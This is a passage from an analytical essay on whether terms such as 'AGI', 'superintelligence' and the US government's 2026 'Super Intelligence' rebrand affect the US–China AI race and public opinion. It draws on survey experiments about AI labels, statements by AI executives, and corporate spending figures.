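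*The Most Dangerous Fiction* also contains a point in favour of using the words more carefully rather than less often. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that some decision-makers expect superintelligence soon while others regard it as fantasy. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders within each country had held vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. Officials would not resolve such a disagreement by avoiding the subject.

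His case depends on what China is doing. He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The strategy is mainly about getting factories, hospitals and other organisations to use AI. The government also has not made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which an all-out national attempt to build AGI would require.

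These accounts support one another less than they seem to, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research on which Transformer's article is largely based. Rendall and two colleagues (October 2026) agree that China does not yet appear bent on racing, but they rely partly on his work and specify that they are describing China's public behaviour. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the three, also concluded that no race to AGI was under way, despite the rhetoric.

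On balance, China is competing hard over AI but does not seem to be staking everything on AGI. There is some evidence of a national push for AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions a Chinese government investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that China had warned its leading AI specialists against travelling to the United States. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But a government can spend heavily on AI to make its factories more productive, and the ambitions of a few companies do not show that the country has a national AGI programme.

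### Who uses race talk, and for what

If the story is largely American, some Americans probably benefit from it, and Transformer gives many examples. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in an argument for looser copyright rules.

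The AI Now Institute similarly complains that the arms-race framing helps make large AI companies seem too strategically important to fail. This evidence for a direct link between race talk and reduced care is better than most, because the speakers were explicitly arguing against rules. However, it shows only what they expected to persuade politicians, not how many votes they changed.

Little of this depends on the term "AGI". Facial recognition is narrow AI, and an argument about copyright applies to any kind of chatbot. Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, the word "China" may affect American AI policy more than "AGI" or any other label.

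In a survey experiment published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about a US–China arms race on the American public. Such experiments can show whether an argument changes opinions, but a message about an arms race contains much more than a label. Another part of their survey, in a chapter published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, came closer to testing words alone. Respondents read that "AI", "robots" or both required careful management. Overall, 82 per cent agreed, and the choice of term made no detectable difference. The survey was done years before ChatGPT, and the respondents were ordinary Americans, not the officials and executives who decide how fast to build AI.

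### The "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The most explicit official call for a race came in November 2024 from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The phrase was not new. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. The alarming language backfired with at least one official, who later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

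Much of the urgency in the commission's sentence comes from the comparison with the atomic bomb, which suggests secrecy, a wartime enemy and a weapon that decides the war. If the commission had called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring very capable general models", it would still have sounded like a race, but the comparison would have seemed odd. A country either has an atomic bomb or lacks one, while very capable models can always become a little more capable. The main effect of "AGI" here is probably to make the comparison work by giving the programme something definite to acquire.

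The comparison could also have served as a warning. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, and that fear was enough to start the project, even though Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb.

It is harder to show that the recommendation changed anything. The Wire China treats it as a sign that fear of losing an AGI race was still prominent in Washington, which makes it as much a result of that fear as a cause. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a bolder claim, describing Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed, as AGI hype in material form. But companies also need data centres to run the products they already sell, so they would have spent some of that money even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

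### One Chinese term with two English translations

Americans trying to find out whether China is racing have to rely partly on translations, and the key term is ambiguous. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, combines 通用 ("general-purpose" or "in common use") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). It can therefore mean either AGI, with all its English connotations, or general-purpose AI, a technology with many uses.

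Under China's five-year plan of March 2026, the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation. An American official might read "general artificial intelligence" as "AGI" and see a rival preparing to race, or as "general-purpose AI" and see an industrial policy for software that could be useful in many kinds of factory. "Explore" hardly suggests a crash programme on either reading. A translator's choice of words could therefore change what Americans believe about how many competitors are racing and how hostile China is, without anything changing in China.

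Some Chinese researchers who use the term clearly mean human-like intelligence. One is Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He thinks true AGI will need a body and doubts that enlarging language models will produce it. Always translating the term as "general-purpose AI" would hide ambitions like his, but using "AGI" every time would make him sound like a competitor of OpenAI, when he is pursuing something rather different.

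Transformer calls the Chinese term for AGI "less loaded" than the English one, but China and the United States differ in too many other ways to conclude that the word makes China calmer about AGI. Chinese companies have less capital and fewer advanced chips, so betting everything on enormous models would make little sense for them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, such as manufacturing and plentiful sector-specific data. China would probably follow much the same strategy if its term were more dramatic but its chips and factories were the same.

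### Washington's race without AGI

American policy is a better comparison, because the belief in AGI weakened while the rivalry with China continued. Under President Biden, several senior officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. Partly for that reason, they tried to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips.

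Key members of the Trump administration at first rejected this view of AGI. Before the government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". But the administration still talked about a race, with market share rather than AGI as the goal. It put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's.

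The change of belief seems to have affected policy. Selling chips to a rival is foolish if the aim is to reach AGI first, but it can make sense if the aim is to have everyone use American technology. The administration later allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as evidence that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. But Nvidia had also lobbied against the restrictions, and a new president had brought in new advisers, so belief about AGI was not the only thing that changed.

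Talk of an AI race also began before officials in Washington began to fear AGI. Transformer dates it to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The Reagan administration had similar fears about Japan in the 1980s. Removing "AGI" from official speeches would therefore be unlikely to end the talk of a race, though it might change what officials think they have to do to win.

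### Would there be a race under any name?

The main rival explanation for the race is that AI is valuable, both sides can see it improving, and people compete for valuable things. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), like Gubrud in 1997, links a more intense race to the capability itself getting closer, amid a wider rivalry between the two countries.

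Commercial competition gives companies a reason to move fast even when nobody describes their products as steps towards AGI. A company whose customers are leaving for a better chatbot will hurry to improve its own. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

AI's military value is just as easy to describe in plain terms. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country quickest to build new technology into its war-fighting would win. He could have made the same argument about radar. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* concludes that talk of an AI cold war comes largely from officials and commentators who see AI, with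 its civilian and military uses, as a key to national security. On this account, people speak of an "AI cold war" because they already fear how AI could be used.

Recent models have made such uses easier to see. In a report on US–China competition, JPMorganChase cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find security flaws that the best human experts had missed. The bank warns that this could suddenly widen the gap between countries and expose hospitals, banks and power companies to attack. A defence minister would want such a model before an enemy had it, even without ever having heard of AGI.

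A rivalry can also escalate through retaliation. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a snowball effect in which the United States restricts technology to slow China down and China looks for ways to retaliate, which prompts harsher measures. Each side is responding to the other's actions, and would do so even if the restrictions referred to "advanced computing" rather than "AGI".

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts much of this. He writes that even people who think superintelligence is a fantasy will want their country to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology, and that this will seem to justify "at least some of the same actions".

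Ordinary commercial and military rivalry explains very well why companies and countries want to be ahead, but less clearly why they would accept a large chance of disaster. A company that expects to lose a few customers might have an enmity of 0.1, and with a lead of 0.2 it would have no reason to take fewer precautions. An official who believes that the first country to reach AGI will rule the rest might have an enmity of 0.8, and would face the 75 per cent chance of disaster in the table. Good's argument could lead someone to that belief without any of the modern terms. But busy officials presumably encounter it more often in a phrase like "the race to AGI", which leaves out the reasons to doubt it, than in a careful argument.

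## Do different labels change what the public thinks?

Experiments can show whether a phrase like "the race to AGI" changes anyone's mind. Most so far have tested members of the public, using older terms such as "AI", "algorithm" and "robot".

The effect of a word is hard to judge by comparing separate studies. People in a study by Lee preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for selecting job applicants, while people in a study by Marcinkowski and colleagues preferred an "AI technology" to humans for assessing university applicants. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* suggests that the choice of term may well explain much of this disagreement. But the studies also differed in their settings and participants, so the wording may have had nothing to do with it.

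### Why chance has to decide who reads which word

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read versions of a text that differ in only one term. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the term must be the cause.

Suppose that 1,000 people read the same description of a system. Half of them read that it is "AGI" and half that it is "a very capable general model". If 60 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second want the government to license it, the estimated label effect is 10 percentage points. The margin of error is:

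**1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.06**

The true effect is therefore probably between 4 and 16 points.

Giving every participant the same description matters as much as assigning the terms at random. If people see only a term, those who read "robot" may picture a machine with arms, while those who read "algorithm" may picture a formula. The two groups would then be judging different things, so the gap between their answers would not be purely an effect of the label.

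### "AI" against "sophisticated statistical model"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) compared terms that researchers had used for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. In the first study, 397 people, mostly from the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms: algorithm, artificial intelligence, automated system, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, robot, sophisticated statistical model or technical system. Given no further description, they rated it from 1 to 5 on six properties.

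The term made the most difference to how familiar the thing seemed, explaining 44 per cent of the variation in answers. It explained 36 per cent for tangibility (how clearly people could picture the thing), 18 per cent for competence, 14 per cent each for controllability and human-likeness, and 11 per cent for complexity. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for competence, against 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model", and 2.39 for human-likeness, against 1.65 for "computer". But "computer" scored 4.23 for competence, so a term doesn't have to sound futuristic to make something seem competent.

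These figures overstate the effect of labels because participants had only the term to go on. People who rated "computer" highly for being familiar and having a shape were describing computers accurately.

The same participants also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks. The term used made no significant difference to their answers. On a five-point scale, average ratings for the highest- and lowest-rated terms were less than 0.2 points apart, while those for predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness were about 1.8 points apart. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with people made participants think of every system simply as "not a human".

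Their second study comes closer to isolating the label. 622 people read a short story about a worker. In one version, a system assigned him to check part of a factory's machinery, using data on which parts had worn out before. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The story called the system by one of six terms, or replaced it with "a manager", and the text was the same for every term. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well.

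| Decision-maker | Fairness, evaluating Chris | Trust, evaluating Chris | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
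| A manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |

When the system evaluated Chris, calling it a "sophisticated statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence" raised its fairness rating by about one point and trust in it by 1.2, a large effect for a change of name. But the advantage vanished when the system assigned work, where "sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest scores in the table. The paper describes the "statistical model" and "algorithm" labels as doing better "overall", but the estimates behind that claim apply only to the evaluation story.

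The task again mattered more than the term. Readers rated "artificial intelligence" 2.6 points fairer when it assigned work than when it evaluated Chris. The term also made no significant difference to how readers answered a longer set of questions about procedure, such as whether it was consistent, unbiased and open to appeal. Readers who thought it less fair for "artificial intelligence" to evaluate Chris did not, on average, find more wrong with its procedure. Each version of the story had only 40 to 48 readers, so the difference between two terms had to be about 0.6 points to stand out from chance, and the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

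Langer and colleagues reused stories from Lee, who had found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. In the new study, this held for "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted the other four, including "algorithm", significantly less than the manager. Langer and colleagues conclude that a researcher's choice of term could decide whether a study supports or contradicts an earlier one. The comparison with Lee gives only limited support for that conclusion. Lee also used the term "algorithm", so terminology cannot explain why the "algorithm" version gave a different result in the new study. Trust in the "robot" was 0.24 points below trust in the manager, and trust in the "artificial intelligence" was 0.44 points below. Only the second gap was statistically significant, but the two gaps are too close to show that the terms had different effects.

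### What people think counts as AI

A label can also change which products people have in mind. In June 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults which of ten applications used "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". They asked each person about only one of these terms, chosen at random, and did not define it. All ten applications used AI or machine learning.

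Most people in the "artificial intelligence" group selected virtual assistants (63 per cent), social robots (64 per cent) and driverless cars (56 per cent). Fewer than half selected Google Search, Google Translate, photo tagging on Facebook, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. One possible reason is the "AI effect", in which people stop thinking of an application as AI once it becomes commonplace.

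The term changed the answers for nine of the ten applications, all except social robots, according to the survey's statistical appendix from the Center for the Governance of AI. On average, the "automation" group selected about one more application than the "artificial intelligence" group, and the "robotics" group selected about half an application fewer. Some participants were evidently not paying attention, since only 68 per cent of the "robotics" group said that industrial robots used robotics.

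Yet people gave much the same answers about "AI" and "robots" when the survey asked about careful management. People can associate different products with two terms and still want the same policy for both. Careful management is also such a modest request that changing the term could do little to increase support. A question about banning the technology might have been a better test of whether the label matters.

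### Products with "AI" in the description

In *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology* (2024), Cicek, Gursoy and Lu surveyed more than 1,000 American adults, some of whom read product descriptions that mentioned AI. PRSA's *Products Labeled ‘AI Powered’ Could Alienate Consumers, Study Finds* (2024) quotes Gursoy as saying that the intention to buy or use the product was significantly lower "in every single case" when AI was mentioned, from vacuum cleaners and televisions to health services. The researchers attribute this to lower emotional trust. Cicek advised companies to describe features and benefits instead of using AI buzzwords, particularly for risky products.

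The term that sent Allbirds's shares up might therefore put off its customers. But a shopper who avoids a vacuum cleaner described as using AI may dislike the word, or she may not want a device that makes its own decisions or collects data about her home. To isolate the effect of the word, the researchers would have needed to tell both groups what the software did and call it "AI" for only one of them.

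### Newer experiments, and the missing one

Zhang and Dafoe's participants answered before ChatGPT existed, as did Langer's. "Artificial intelligence" now probably makes many people think of a chatbot they have used, so the old ratings are best treated as evidence of what people thought at the time.

Not all of the newer experiments find label effects. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, published in 2025, found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made people neither more nor less inclined to blame it in stories about particular situations.

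In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), people saw identical behaviour after reading that it came from either another person or a computer algorithm. On average, they rated the algorithm's confidence at 56.8 and the person's at 48.0. This shows that a label can change how people interpret the same evidence. But "person" and "algorithm" refer to different things, and somebody who expects computers to be more accurate has a reason to interpret their behaviour differently.

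No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned "AGI", "superintelligence" and a plain description to the same system. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has the closest recent design. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of texts. Some packets described an AI system in human terms, others used plain terms, and a fifth packet contained articles about large-scale disasters. Researchers could test "AGI" the same way by changing only the system's name in the packet.

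### What ordinary polls can show

An ordinary poll gives everyone the same wording, so it can't show whether different wording would have changed their answers. It can track opinion over time if the question stays the same, but a change like the US Census Bureau's rewording of its question about AI makes results harder to compare. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) reported asking Americans in two successive years when an AI "as smart as a human" would first exist. In the first year 56 per cent expected it by the end of the 2030s, and in the second 55 per cent did.

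In its 2023 AIMS survey of American opinion on the moral and social standing of AI, the Sentience Institute asked when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would exist, without defining any of them. The median forecasts were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others.

Many definitions treat AGI and human-level AI as roughly the same thing, so the three-year gap looks like an effect of the labels. The institute interprets the gap to mean that people expect AI to become general first and reach human level shortly afterwards, which is coherent because breadth and skill are different scales. But many respondents may never have heard of AGI and may have guessed, and "general" sounds less impressive than "human-level". Without definitions, nobody can tell which explanation is right. The institute deliberately left them out to get a baseline of what people already took the terms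 to mean, and warned that question wording shapes such answers.

Forecasts also change with the definition. In December 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI, which had an easier test, in March 2026, and AGI more than six years later, in August 2032. In the Sentience Institute's survey of the public, the median date for AGI was around 2025. That date has passed, but whether the public was right depends on the definition of AGI, which the survey didn't give.

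In the AIMS survey's policy questions, 63 per cent supported banning the development of AGI smarter than humans, and 64 per cent supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Only the first proposal used the term "AGI", so the term does not seem to have made much difference. But the proposals differ in other ways, and both contain the alarming phrase "smarter than humans". Whether a question asks about support or opposition may matter more. When asked about support, 71 per cent favoured government regulation that slows AI development, but when asked about opposition, 37 per cent opposed it, making a total of 108 per cent.

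Replacing "AGI" with plain English does not remove the ambiguity either. When Dupont and colleagues asked about an AI "as smart as a human", 28 per cent of respondents thought it already existed. Over 40 per cent thought an AI would have to be able to feel emotions to be that smart, which few of the experts' definitions of AGI require.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, avoided "AGI" and "superintelligence" in its survey. It asked 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and gave them a brief description of each. The results, in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), were:

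- For expert-level AI, 17 per cent thought that nobody should ever develop it, and another 40 per cent wanted development to stop until it was proven safe and controllable.
- For superhuman AI, 64 per cent chose one of those two positions.
- Only 5 per cent wanted developers to build either kind as quickly as possible.
- Just under half, 49 per cent, expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

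The 64 per cent here is not directly comparable with the 63 per cent who wanted to ban AGI in 2023, so the similar figures don't show that dropping "AGI" made no difference. The 2025 figure includes people who would allow superhuman AI once scientists agreed that it was safe, a much easier position to accept than a ban, and the surveys were two years apart. The gap between 57 per cent for expert-level AI and 64 per cent for superhuman AI is not evidence of a label effect either, because superhuman AI would be more powerful.

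In 2023, about half the public expected AGI within two years, and in 2025, about half expected expert-level AI within two years. Many respondents may just use "two years" to mean "soon".

### Do stories about extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics of terms like "superintelligence" fear that they turn attention to imaginary disasters and away from problems such as biased software and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this idea in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

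Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

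The table compares people who read headlines about threats to humanity with people who read no headlines. The P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted for the many effects that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Belief | Experiment and scale | Effect of the headlines | Adjusted P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
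| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the effects on beliefs about those harms would be negative. Only one of the seven effects is negative, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It deserves some weight, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The February result points the other way, since reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing ordinary harms too. In the June experiment, people in every group rated immediate harms as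 more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against distraction in individual readers, at least shortly after they read the headlines. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a reader can worry about two things at once but a regulator with ten investigators has to choose what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

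The experiments also tested stories rather than names, because the headlines, like the arms-race messages in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, made claims that could convince people. Even so, their largest effect was 0.28 points on the five-point scale, or 7 per cent of the scale's range. Changing "artificial intelligence" to "sophisticated statistical model" in the story about Chris's evaluation raised fairness ratings by about a sixth of the scale. The two studies asked about different things, but one plausible reason for the gap is that people already had opinions about AI but knew almost nothing about the system that evaluated Chris. Langer and colleagues similarly expect a term to matter less when people know how well a system works. If so, "AGI" would have its largest effect on people who have never heard of it.

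### From answers to actions

Nearly all of this evidence is what people say in surveys. Langer and colleagues did not observe whether anyone used a system, and they hypothesize that higher trust would lead to more use. They also speculate that the European Commission's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" would have attracted less public attention as guidelines for "Trustworthy Computer Programs". That seems likely, but their experiments did not measure attention.

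Cicek and colleagues measured the intention to buy, but someone who says she would avoid an AI vacuum cleaner may still buy one when it is on sale. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring behaviour by including a petition for responsible AI development that participants could support and sign, but their article's main text gives no results for it.

Share prices of renamed companies are better evidence about behaviour, because investors risked their own money, but investors are not typical of the public. An experiment could measure ordinary people's behaviour by paying participants a few dollars and letting them donate some of it to a group that campaigns for limits on either "AGI" or "very capable general models".

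## What happened when companies and the US government changed the label?

Some of the people who use these terms most have changed their vocabulary. In 2025 and 2026 several leading executives spoke dismissively about "AGI", and in September 2026 the US government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The technology stayed the same when the words changed, so both cases provide some evidence about the effects of labels. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, which nobody seems to have run, because the speakers chose when to change their words and had reasons for doing so.

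### Four executives who backed away from "AGI"

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was early to dismiss companies' claims to have reached AGI. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing by 10 per cent. The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave him an obvious reason to play down such claims.

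In August 2025, CNBC asked Sam Altman whether GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that month, brought AGI closer. He replied that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because people and companies define it differently. Dismissing the term was a convenient way to avoid the question, but the AGI clause gave Altman the opposite incentive to Nadella's, which makes his remark a little more credible.

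Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told CNBC in January 2026 that the idea of AGI might be outdated. She said AI had already passed human ability by some definitions, though there was still a lot it could not do. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which care more about whether a model can do a particular job than whether it counts as AGI. Her brother, Dario Amodei, had already been using "powerful AI" instead of "AGI" for more than a year.

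Jensen Huang said on an Nvidia earnings call that AGI had already been achieved "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* reports that he wanted people to ask instead whether AI was doing useful work and "generating profitable tokens" (tokens are the small units of text that models process). That standard is convenient for Nvidia, which sells AI chips. TechRadar points out that it is also a poor test of safety, because scams can be profitable.

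All four had something to gain, but their complaint about vagueness could still be right. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who weren't selling chips or chatbots, made much the same complaint.

### A partial retreat

The executives still sometimes used the term. Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026, three days after Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Saying that AGI has arrived and calling the term senseless both free a company from having to explain when it will deliver AGI, so the two claims are less contradictory than they look.

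Other companies adopted a grander term, "superintelligence". Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025, and that July Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an earnings release that he was excited to build "personal superintelligence for everyone in the world". In November 2025 Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, who described its aim as "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft's contract with OpenAI explains the timing better than fashion does, because a revision in October 2025 had just freed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

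More companies also began using such terms in official filings, despite the retreat from them. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* describes a count by the investment firm The Motley Fool of companies that used "AGI", "superintelligence" or similar terms when discussing their own business in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The firm found 29 such companies between January 2023 and mid-October 2026, 21 of which first used the terms after June 2025. Fourteen companies described the technology as an opportunity and six as a risk.

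But 29 is a small number. Of the 515 companies in two major American stock indexes, 437 mentioned AI in the annual reports they filed in 2026, and only Meta used any of the AGI terms. Executives evidently talk about AGI more freely in interviews than in documents that investors can sue them over.

### Spending rose anyway

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. Most people in the industry expected much of this to go on data centres and chips for AI. Planned spending rose as the word "AGI" went out of fashion, which suggests that the money may not have depended on excitement about the word.

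This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that the boom would collapse without the word, but it doesn't show that the word had no effect. Of the four executives above, only Nadella runs one of the four companies doing the spending. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, was still discussing AGI in June 2025, when he said it was possible shortly after 2030. Meta had moved to "superintelligence", which promises more. So this wasn't a clean test of whether the spending would continue without an exciting label.

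A modest effect would also be impossible to detect. If waning enthusiasm for the term "AGI" had cut the four companies' planned spending by 5 per cent, they would otherwise have planned about $763 billion. Nobody could identify the missing $38 billion in a year when the total rose by $315 billion, because growing demand for AI products, plans made years earlier and fear of falling behind were all pushing spending up.

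Meta's fundraising in October 2026 has the same problem. The company planned to raise nearly $100 billion, and Zuckerberg described its AI assistant, Muse, as "how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone". Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports that Meta increased one part of the share sale from $22.5 billion to $25 billion. The word "superintelligence" may have attracted some buyers, but they may also have had other reasons to invest. Meta has an enormous advertising business, and Nvidia, which agreed to invest $3 billion, was expanding a partnership in which Meta uses its chips.

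### From "artificial" to "super"

The American government made a more drastic change, which began with President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". At an AI summit in July 2025, he told the audience that he couldn't stand the name because he did not like anything artificial. "It's not artificial. It's genius", he said, according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*.

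He returned to the subject in September 2026, when he asked his followers online to vote on a new name. Reports of the options differ. Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială* lists "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, and notes that the eventual winner was not among them. NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！民調僅25%挺他 法律效力也成謎* describes a vote between "super" and "superior". There may have been more than one vote, since Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) refers to "polls".

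Trump announced the new name to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said American documents would use it from then on, and he hoped documents around the world would too. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, when it was really amazing. In the same speech, he dismissed fears that AI would kill everyone, comparing people who warned of this to those who had warned about global warming.

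He also told the assembly that "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence, wins". This statement could increase enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues model it, because it makes losing sound permanent. But most of its force comes from "whoever wins" rather than "SI", and Trump's officials already talked about winning when they used the old name.

A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), the text of which Hindustan Times reprints. The order requires executive branch agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

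According to the order, today's most advanced systems "far exceed" what people envisioned when they first used the term "artificial intelligence", and the new name better captures their promise. Journalists mostly attributed the change to public relations. Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve opinions of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity bills and lost jobs. Accuracy and public relations are compatible motives, since Trump may think that AI is unpopular because its name undersells it.

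The order's own definition weakens the argument from accuracy. For now, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" covered in an existing federal law. Broadly, this means machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. That includes GPT-6 Astra, but also programs that recommend films, none of which comes close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

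The order is useful for studying labels because, unlike Dario Amodei with "powerful AI", Trump changed only the term and kept the definition, at least in law. But he attached his own name to the new term, and many people's reactions to "Super Intelligence" will depend on what they think of him.

The existing definition was meant to be temporary. The order gave the president's assistant for science and technology 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump proposed legislation with a new federal definition that reflects the abilities of advanced systems. No such proposal seems to have become public by the start of December, but officials may still have met the deadline, because the order didn't require them to publish it.

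If "Super Intelligence" came to mean only the most advanced systems, it would no longer cover the film recommender. Agencies would still need a name for that software, but the order commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old name.

### The threat to make the name mandatory

On 28 November, the day of the deadline, Trump complained online that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He added that Paul Atkins, the SEC chairman, would "soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "Super Intelligence".

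Atkins's agency regulates what listed companies tell investors, so it could not tell a television presenter what to say about AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), the agency could use its legal power to define terms and tell companies that using a similar term in place of "super intelligence" would mislead investors. Its staff could also issue guidance and question companies that ignored it. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge the rule as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

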